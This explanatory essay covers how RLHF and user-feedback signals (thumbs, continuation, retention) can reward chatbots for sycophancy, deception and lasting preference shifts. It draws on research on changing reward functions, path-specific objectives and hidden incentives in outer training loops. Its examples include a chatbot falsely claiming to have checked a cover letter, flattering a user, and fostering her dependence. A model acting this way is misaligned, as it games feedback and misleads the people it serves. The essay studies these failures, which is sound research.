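# Annotator Feedback and User Feedback as Sources of Manipulation Incentives in Chatbots

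## Who rates a chatbot, and how ratings become training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies train these models partly on human approval. Some of it comes from annotators, people paid to judge answers, usually to somebody else's question. Some comes from users, who press a thumbs-up button, send another message or come back the next day. Chatbots often win approval by being useful, but they can also win it by flattering raters, deceiving them, or changing them into people who approve more easily. The last is the most troubling because its effects can outlast the conversation. Whether feedback rewards it depends on who gives the feedback, when they give it, and how the training procedure uses it.

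### From next-word prediction to a reward

Training starts with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict what follows, but a model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B at this stage continuing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had several further stages of training, answers in two sentences that give Bush's name and his dates in office.

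Those further stages usually include reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences from rankings covering about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated the answers in this stage, so the chatbot was trained on predictions of the contractors' preferences.

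The prediction uses a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A praises the letter and suggests one small change. Answer B points out that the opening only repeats the CV and needs rewriting. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a judge prefers A is

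$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the annotator picks A, the loss (the penalty that training tries to shrink) is $-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Suppose the reward model starts with scores of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. It gives A a 27% chance of winning, so the annotator's choice produces a loss of 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once the two scores have swapped, A's predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. The annotator's reason doesn't affect the loss either, so someone who picks A because B is wrong about the opening changes the scores by the same amount as someone who picks A because praise is pleasant to read.

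Reinforcement learning then maximises the score with a correction. In InstructGPT the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives that answer and $\pi_0$ the probability under the earlier model that only imitated the contractors. The second term charges the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how hard it can push on the reward model's mistakes. Each training episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score. Nothing that might have happened afterwards entered the reward.

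Since 2022, some newer methods have trained chatbots directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. AI judges also now supply much of the preference data that people once supplied, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What counts as a rating from a user

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why user feedback attracts companies: it costs them nothing, it fits their commercial interest in satisfied and frequent users, and it lets the chatbot adapt to each person. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) adds that expert annotators do not represent the goals and values of the people who use the product.

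Users mostly see one answer at a time, so they usually have no pair to compare. Han and colleagues therefore treat feedback as a yes-or-no label on a single answer in its context. Many things can serve as the label, such as whether the user writes again. A classifier learns the probability $p$ of a yes, with a loss of $-\log p$ if the label is yes and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is no. If the classifier gave the applicant a 60% chance of writing again, the loss is 0.51 if she did and 0.92 if she closed the app instead.

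A thumbs rating is a deliberate judgment of one message. OpenAI used these ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Users rarely give them. Only about one in a thousand Meta AI messages receives a heart reaction, which is a similar signal. Han and colleagues count every message without a heart as negative, so a satisfied user who doesn't react is counted the same as an annoyed one.

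Continuation and retention are behavioural signals, from which the company infers the user's opinion without asking for it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes work on Meta's user-created AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, counts a continuation when the user carries on within ten minutes of an answer. It treats this as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content, though people also write again when the first answer missed the point. Retention means that the user comes back, for example the next day or, in one of Han and colleagues' analyses, between the eighth and the fourteenth day after the first. Because a return can follow many messages over several days, somebody has to decide which message deserves the credit. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

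Companies often combine feedback from annotators and users. In Meta's experiments with heart reactions, a reward model built on annotators' judgements of helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and another for safety had 0.3, while the heart model added a further 0.1 or 0.3. Nie and colleagues also made annotators' preferences the main reward, because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predicted continuations and thumbs-ups only to help select answers for the model to imitate.

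### Annotators and users side by side

| | Annotator | User |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ranks or scores answers under written instructions | Uses the chatbot; rates if inclined, and supplies behavioural signals regardless |
| View | The prompt or conversation, and the candidate answers | Their own conversation and purposes, but often not what the system did out of sight |
| What the chatbot can learn about the rater | Usually nothing, since the prompt is someone else's | Whatever the user has typed |
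| Consequences of the answer | Fall on other people | Fall on the user, often after the rating |
| Return | Moves on to another prompt | May come back to the same chatbot for months |

InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could get it wrong. The contractors scored quality from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as invented facts and harmful advice. For a while they also judged whether an output was potentially harmful in general, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. An annotator comparing the two reviews of the cover letter has the same difficulty, since she will never learn whether the applicant got an interview. The applicant rates the review weeks before finding out.

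Individual annotators' quirks have a fairly small effect on the reward. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The preferences a chatbot can learn to please are therefore mostly ones that annotators share. User feedback can make the reward more personal. Meta's heart-reaction model uses up to ten turns of conversation to score an answer, so the same words can earn a different score depending on who is asking.

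Some annotators, however, are partly in the user's position because they hold the conversation themselves and rate it as they go. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk that they will reward answers that agree with them. He also lists as an open question whether repeatedly labelling preferences changes the annotator's own preferences.

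*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply independent evidence about facts, including what a community finds offensive. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict binds the company because of whom they represent. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. He places Anthropic's early work under evidence because its crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit.

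Users do not fit this scheme well. They are not extensions of anyone, since nobody gave them instructions and no designer can overrule them about whether they enjoyed an answer. Their ratings are good evidence of enjoyment but weaker evidence of quality. Han and colleagues found that their heart-reaction model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users surely have some say over the service they receive, but Coyne's version of authority requires a random or representative group. The users who press a heart are neither, and their hearts are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. The applicant's rating also helps train the model that strangers will use, and her say over her own conversation gives her no obvious right to decide how the chatbot treats them. If the chatbot has altered what she wants, her rating is still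 accurate evidence of her present wishes, but its authority is about as doubtful as that of consent obtained by deceit.

### Two meanings of "online"

In product work, "online" means that live users are involved. An online test randomly assigns users to different versions of a chatbot and compares their behaviour. In the RLHF literature, a method is online when the model being trained produces new answers during training and learns from scores on those answers, rather than from a fixed collection. Lambert notes that a related term, "on-policy", strictly means data from the most recent version of the model, but is used more loosely in discussions of preference data to mean data from the current family of models.

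Neither meaning of "online" implies the other. Ouyang and colleagues could collect fresh data without involving users by sending their newest model's outputs to contractors. Meta's heart-reaction training used hearts from logged conversations with real users, and a reward model trained on those logs later scored new answers that no user had seen. An RLHF researcher could call that last step online even though the users who gave the hearts had already left the conversation. People can react only to answers they receive, so it matters which meaning a source intends.

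### Exploiting, misleading and changing the rater

The job applicant from the earlier example still needs a new opening for her letter. A chatbot can earn a good rating by telling her so in a way that helps, but it can also earn a good rating it doesn't deserve.

One route exploits a bias the rater already has, so the chatbot doesn't have to change anything about the rater. The applicant likes to hear that she is right, so when she says she thinks the letter is finished, the chatbot agrees.

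The chatbot may instead mislead her, that is, give her a false belief about the answer she is judging. For example, it might say it has checked the letter against every requirement in the job advertisement when it has not. She has no way of seeing this, so her thumbs-up rewards the chatbot for a false claim.

Changing the rater takes longer, at least in this example. Over several weeks, the chatbot praises each draft and calls her friend's corrections pedantic. She stops showing the friend her drafts. She comes to want encouragement more than correction, and she brings every letter to the chatbot. She gives it higher ratings and visits more often. She now gives a thumbs-down to a blunt review that she would have welcomed in the first week.

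Two imaginary tests help to distinguish these routes. In the first, someone tells the applicant the truth about the answer in front of her. Her rating should collapse if the chatbot won it by deception, but may well survive if the chatbot won it through her taste for agreement. In the second, the applicant as she was before the first conversation rates today's answer. If she would have marked it lower, and the difference comes from what the chatbot did to her in between, the chatbot has gained by changing her. Real conversations mix the routes. Flattery pleases her and misinforms her about the letter at once, and a month of it may leave her with a lasting desire for it. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better information protects a rater against deception, but it may not undo a change in what she wants.

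Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" when a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Their simulated conversations illustrate different ways this can happen. In the therapy conversations, the user rewards the chatbot for endorsing a desire the user already has. In the booking conversations, the user cannot see that a booking has failed, so the chatbot can claim it succeeded. In the advice conversations, the user is undecided about something such as trying a cigarette, and the chatbot can encourage an act whose pleasant result leads the user to give higher ratings later. They also mention users who deliberately reward harmful behaviour to corrupt the model, which is a separate problem because these users want that behaviour.

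Feedback gaming means getting good feedback by harmful or deceptive means, through any route. Sycophancy is a narrower term for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It usually exploits an existing bias, and whether it also changes people over time is an empirical question. Manipulation is covert, deceptive or exploitative influence that the person would not endorse if they understood it, and it can occur on any of the routes. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person wants or values. The applicant's settled dislike of criticism a month after a compliment is a preference shift, but her good mood just after the compliment is not. Preference shifts can also happen without manipulation. For example, a patient tutor changes what a pupil values, and the pupil's later ratings may rise for good reasons.

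A behaviour is incentivised when it would raise the training objective. A chatbot may never learn a form of manipulation that is incentivised in this sense, and it may also change its users in ways that its training never rewarded.

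## When a training objective rewards changing the rater

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same while a system learns to satisfy them. This assumption rules out asking whether the system would score better by changing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and work out which objectives reward changing a person's preferences.

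### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores the step. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person to this picture. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, the person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they would judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A transition function,

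$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person. The action $a_t$ appears in it, so what the system does now can move $\theta$. For the job applicant, $s$ is the conversation and the draft letter, and $\theta$ includes her taste for encouragement, which a month of praise can strengthen.

A DR-MDP treats a passing mood and a lasting preference shift alike because it represents both as changes in $\theta$. The researchers would prefer to separate beliefs and appetites from preferences, but they doubt that current methods of learning rewards from people can make that distinction.

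Once $\theta$ can change, an instruction to maximise the person's reward is incomplete, because it leaves open which version of the person does the judging. The real-time objective has each step judged by the person as they are at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The initial-reward objective has every step judged by the person as they were at the start:

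$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In both, $H$ is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A chatbot trained to maximise a user's thumbs ratings over a series of conversations would also come close to it.

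### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. The real-time totals when Bob starts in his natural state are as follows.

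| Steps counted | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure loses 100 because the natural Bob judges it. The converted Bob judges all the later ones, and each earns 100. After two steps the system's total is 0, while doing nothing would have earned 20. Over three or more steps, influencing Bob is the best policy.

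The natural Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, and the converted Bob would give the same score to ten steps without them. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. They also give an example with exactly the same numbers in which it is less obvious that the person's original preferences should decide. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and would want them even at times when she was tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, although she may also have a right to be left alone. The analysis can therefore show that an objective rewards changing someone, but calling the change manipulation requires a further judgement.

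The real-time objective can even reward a change that every version of the person opposes. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person scores the same options at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. But over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The total is higher because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything. A chatbot could gain in the same way from a user who had started giving thumbs-ups more freely, even if that user still preferred the honest answer to the flattering one.

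### Judging by the initial preferences

Fixing the judge at the start seems to solve Bob's problem. The natural Bob rates every exposure −100, so the best policy is to leave him alone for as long as he uses the system.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when he arrives. Every exposure then earns 100, and the best policy keeps him as he is. If he drifted back to his natural state, the objective would reward converting him again, regardless of what he wanted by then. The paper's term for this is reward lock-in. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state is likely to say he wants to stay in it.

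The researchers give a therapy chatbot as a more realistic case. Its developers learn a personal reward model from a user called Charlie while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, scoring every turn with that model. The chatbot may learn to encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

An objective that judges outcomes only by a person's initial preferences can also reward changing the person away from those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the objective still counts only his old ambition, so the optimal policy under that objective is to keep urging him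 on.

### How many later ratings count

An invented example makes the effect of the horizon easier to see. Suppose that the applicant asks for help with her weak opening. The chatbot can explain what is wrong, or it can rewrite the paragraph for her without explanation. She finds the rewrite less satisfying and rates it 0.3 lower. But she has learned nothing, so she depends on the chatbot for her next letter, and her dependence adds 0.2 to each later rating. Over $T$ turns, the rewrite changes the total reward by

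$$0.2(T-1) - 0.3.$$

The change is −0.3 at one turn, −0.1 at two, +0.1 at three and +1.5 at ten. An annotator who rates the rewrite and never returns gives no later ratings, so the change stays at −0.3.

$T$ is the number of ratings that training credits to the answer, which may be far fewer than the applicant gives. If a company trains on each thumbs rating separately, $T$ is 1 even for someone who uses the chatbot every day for a year (though retraining and version testing can make later behaviour count again). Many training methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ turns later by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If the applicant never stopped using the chatbot, her later ratings would add $0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and fostering dependence would increase the total reward whenever $\gamma$ was above 0.6.

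Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time objective for cases with two cognitive states, where each action's effect is certain and the person cannot change back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it, every optimal policy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward is lost in changing the person, because the loss happens only once and its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular chatbot will discover the change during training.

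Shortening the training horizon prevents some kinds of influence but can encourage others, which the paper gives as the reason earlier researchers who disagreed about this remedy could all point to good examples. A chatbot trained on five-step episodes cannot practise a ten-step persuasion, and it has less time to make up for reward lost at the start, as Bob's case shows. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. With a horizon of one step, clickbait is the best policy, and only a longer horizon counts the lost trust against it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The paper's appendix also describes a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon eliminates clickbait but makes getting users addicted worthwhile.

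With a small change to the dependence example, a short horizon would no longer remove the incentive to foster dependence. If the applicant rated the rewrite 0.1 *higher* than the explanation, the rewrite would earn more reward even at $T=1$. Annotators who shared her preference for a finished paragraph over a lesson would reward it too, and they could train a chatbot to foster dependence without becoming dependent themselves. A short horizon also makes a chatbot less useful, because the chatbot gets no credit for a clarifying question that improves its next three answers.

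### What the framework implies about RLHF

Carroll and colleagues compare the standard form of RLHF, as in InstructGPT, with two objectives. One is final reward, in which the person as they are at the end judges everything that came before:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Final reward fits annotator feedback because annotators read the answers before choosing between them, so they judge in whatever state of mind the answers have produced. Final reward favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one, since the converted Bob is the only judge. The researchers understand sycophancy and deception this way. Unless developers take precautions, training may lead a model to win the annotator's vote by flattery, an authoritative tone or concealment.

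The paper also compares standard RLHF to myopic reward, which counts each step alone. InstructGPT's single-answer training episodes match this closely. The paper places long-horizon training of language models against a learned reward model closer to the initial-reward objective, which risks lock-in. All these comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, and they are loose enough that standard RLHF resembles two different objectives.

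The claim about final reward is also narrower for an annotator giving a one-shot rating, because an answer can gain by changing her mind only between the moment she starts reading and the moment she chooses. That still gives it plenty of opportunity to exploit her biases or mislead her. If the answer also gives her a lasting taste for flattery, that may affect how she judges other answers next month, but it doesn't increase this answer's reward.

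### When a frozen reward model still rewards changing the user

A reward model built from annotators' judgements can reward a chatbot for changing the user in multi-turn training, where a person or a simulated user replies to the chatbot. This can happen even though the annotators never meet the user and the reward model stays the same throughout the training run. If the chatbot is trained only on single answers to fixed prompts, it gains nothing by changing the user.

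Let $h_t$ be the conversation so far, $y_t$ the chatbot's answer, $u_t$ the user's reply and $r$ the frozen reward model. The total reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t, y_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, y_t, u_t).$$

The user's cognitive state does not appear in this sum, but it affects the reply $u_t$, which is part of the reward model's input when it scores the next answer. An answer can therefore increase later rewards by changing the user's cognitive state.

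Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frozen reward model gives a candid review of the cover letter 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5. After the candid review, the applicant is defensive and starts an argument, in which the chatbot's best answer scores 0.4. After the flattering one, she is delighted and makes an easy request, and the chatbot's answer scores 0.8. Over the two turns, candour totals 1.1 and flattery 1.3, so training on the total favours flattery even though the reward model scored the candid review higher. Her delight may be only a mood, but if it grew into a lasting preference for praise, the chatbot could gain the same advantage in every later turn included in the total.

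The size of this advantage depends on whether the reward model gives higher scores in pleasant conversations. Reward models are usually trained in a way that does little to prevent this. Annotators compare answers to the same conversation, and only the gap between the scores affects the loss, so a reward model could add ten points to every answer in a friendly conversation and still predict the annotators' choices equally well. The extra points are harmless when the prompt is fixed, because every candidate answer gets them, but they become an incentive once the chatbot can influence how friendly the conversation is. Meta has reported reward models that give too much weight to the user's earlier sentiment.

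The incentive to change the user also depends on how developers produce the user's replies during training. If they train on logged conversations and keep the logged replies whatever the chatbot writes, its answers cannot alter those replies, so the incentive disappears. If a second language model plays the user, the chatbot can gain by changing the simulated user, and the effect on real people depends on how closely they resemble the simulated one.

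### Leaving out the reward that passes through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a reward function that ignores someone's preferences can still reward changing them if those preferences affect something the function does count. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Because it would be hard to specify which beliefs a system should encourage, the researchers try to remove any incentive to influence beliefs.

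Their method traces the paths by which an action affects the reward. A recommendation can earn a click because it suits the user's tastes, or because earlier recommendations have changed those tastes. A path-specific objective counts only the first kind of effect. It calculates the reward from an action $a$ as if the delicate state, here the user's tastes, had developed as it would have under some default action $\bar{a}$.

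They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them. The path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way and has no incentive to pull them out.

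In the cover letter example, the method would score the second turn using the reply the applicant would have sent if the flattery had not affected her mood or tastes. Nobody can observe that reply, and experiments can identify path-specific effects of this kind only over a single time step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes: simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how the delicate state normally develops, or hold that state at its present value. They count a frozen model of a user's preferences as an example of the third. A chatbot reward model built from annotators' feedback does not do the same job, because it freezes the annotators' judgement while the user can still change.

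Even a perfect calculation would protect people only if the delicate state were "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive behind it rarely does harm. The researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. They think political beliefs might be stable, since people already face many influences, but they call proving stability an open challenge.

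Their own recommender simulation has no such stability. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every ten rounds, the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, and the researchers applied their method to the scores used to rank them. All three substitutes slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A chatbot might change its users in the same way if it gave warm answers because annotators liked them, and years of warm answers left people less willing to hear criticism. Removing the incentive to change users would not prevent this, because the chatbot would still give the warm answers that annotators liked.

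### Penalising preference shifts in simulated recommenders

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests whether a system would learn to exploit such incentives, using a simulated media recommender. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could learn to make recommendations that altered the simulated users' content preferences. The paper also argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering do not work for this one. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy when the simulation makes it available, but no simulation of this kind can establish how readily real users' preferences would shift.

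In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also built simulated users and tried to stop a recommender from shifting their preferences. The users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Some sets of preferences made users' choices more predictable, which made the users easier to engage. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users strongly toward one such set. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less far.

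The researchers then added two terms to the training objective. One measures how engaging the chosen items would have been to users with their initial preferences. The other measures the same thing for the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Training with all three measures weighted equally produced these cumulative scores.

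| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but the content it led users to consume had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers describe this reduction as slight, but a company might not. The improvement in the last two columns is less surprising than it looks, because the penalised systems were trained directly on those measures.

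These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have to estimate that from past behaviour, so the researchers trained a model on the users' choices and used it both to train new recommenders and to evaluate them. The penalised recommender still scored much higher, with a true combined score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made that system look much less harmful than it was.

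Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and that their method needs a model of how users' preferences affect their choices. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, but random answers from a chatbot would not show how a person would have developed without one. The method also penalizes any preference shift not listed as safe, so a chatbot language tutor would lose reward for giving a pupil a taste for harder books.

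In the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues try to allow good influence with a different rule. The system may change a person only if every version of that person would rate the results at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Of the eight objectives they compare, only this one guarantees that no version of the person ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing. It is also so cautious that Bob's system would never show him a conspiracy theory and Diana's trainer would never suggest that she get off the sofa.

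## How retraining and version testing add incentives

A chatbot trained on one rating at a time has an optimisation horizon of one, so training does not reward it for changing a user in ways that raise later ratings. But companies usually retrain a chatbot on feedback from people who have been using the last version, and they test competing versions on live users before choosing one to keep. These outer loops can reward effects that individual training steps do not.

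### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. The researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

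The change may be in what a given user wants or in who the users are. If the cover letter chatbot teaches the applicant to prefer praise, it has changed what she wants. If the applicants who wanted criticism give up and leave, only those who like praise remain to rate it. Its average rating rises in both cases, although in the second nobody's preferences have changed. Such shifts can also be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts, and a chatbot that taught people to ask clearer questions would also change its inputs.

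They call an incentive *present*, or the behaviour incentivised, when the behaviour would raise performance. In the earlier dependence example, rewriting the applicant's paragraph without explanation raises the total of ten ratings by 1.5, so on that measure the incentive to foster dependence is present. If each training step uses only one rating, the incentive is *hidden*, meaning the chatbot would not learn to foster dependence more often than chance, however large the model or long the training. If training credits all ten ratings to the rewrite, the incentive is *revealed*, meaning a capable enough model would learn the behaviour with enough experience. The chatbot has *pursued* the incentive only if it does foster dependence. It might not, perhaps because training ended early or another way of raising ratings was easier to learn.

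A developer who relies on an incentive staying hidden needs to know what hides it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training procedure could reveal an incentive even when the reward stayed the same.

### Two unit tests

The change they studied most was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary training steps are the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop.

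In one test, a program predicts two random numbers, each centred on zero, and its loss is the squared error. Zero is the best guess for both, but if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next numbers easier to predict. A program that makes such guesses fails the test because it accepts a higher loss now to change its future data.

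The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns the agent 0.5 more in the present round and reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it ought to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it earns later rewards that the agent's training was supposed to exclude. Cooperation is like the unexplained rewrite, which loses the chatbot some reward now but earns it more later.

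Ordinary gradient training almost never failed either test. Failures became frequent with population-based training and a large population, although the loss and rewards were unchanged. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and a shorter interval between outer-loop steps gives more chances to copy it.

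Population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon does not explain all of this. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributed. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its cooperation tends to coincide with a high reward. They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over the interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with no outer loop and no credit for future reward learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, so a horizon of one does not guarantee defection. This result required a specially chosen starting position, without which the agent always learned to defect.

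### Context swapping and the recommender

The researchers' remedy was context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive collects the reward, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the one that cooperated. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

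It did not work in the third experiment, which simulated a news recommender much like the one Farquhar and colleagues later used. Users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, and came back more or less often depending on how much they liked it. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and used population-based training to select the recommenders for accuracy.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it changed users' interests faster and further. The user base also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it had typically shrunk to a single type. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not significantly affect the speed or size of the changes. The researchers think it was unsuited to this environment because the copies of the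 environment drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be a poor one in another. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, it shows only that an outer loop can enlarge them.

### Retraining on users the last version has changed

The Q-learning result is relevant to a company that retrains on its own logs. Suppose every user would rate an explanation 0.3 higher than a rewrite, but dependence adds 0.4 to any rating. If all the users who receive rewrites are dependent and none of those who receive explanations are, rewrites will average 0.1 higher in the logs. A reward model that cannot distinguish dependent users from others will learn that rewrites are better. No training step optimized for future ratings, but training now rewards the chatbot for dependence that its earlier answers produced.

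Annotators' paired comparisons avoid this error because both answers belong to the same conversation. Thumbs ratings are subject to it because each rating usually concerns only one answer. A reward model that takes the conversation as input can correct for some of the difference between users, but only as far as that difference shows in the text.

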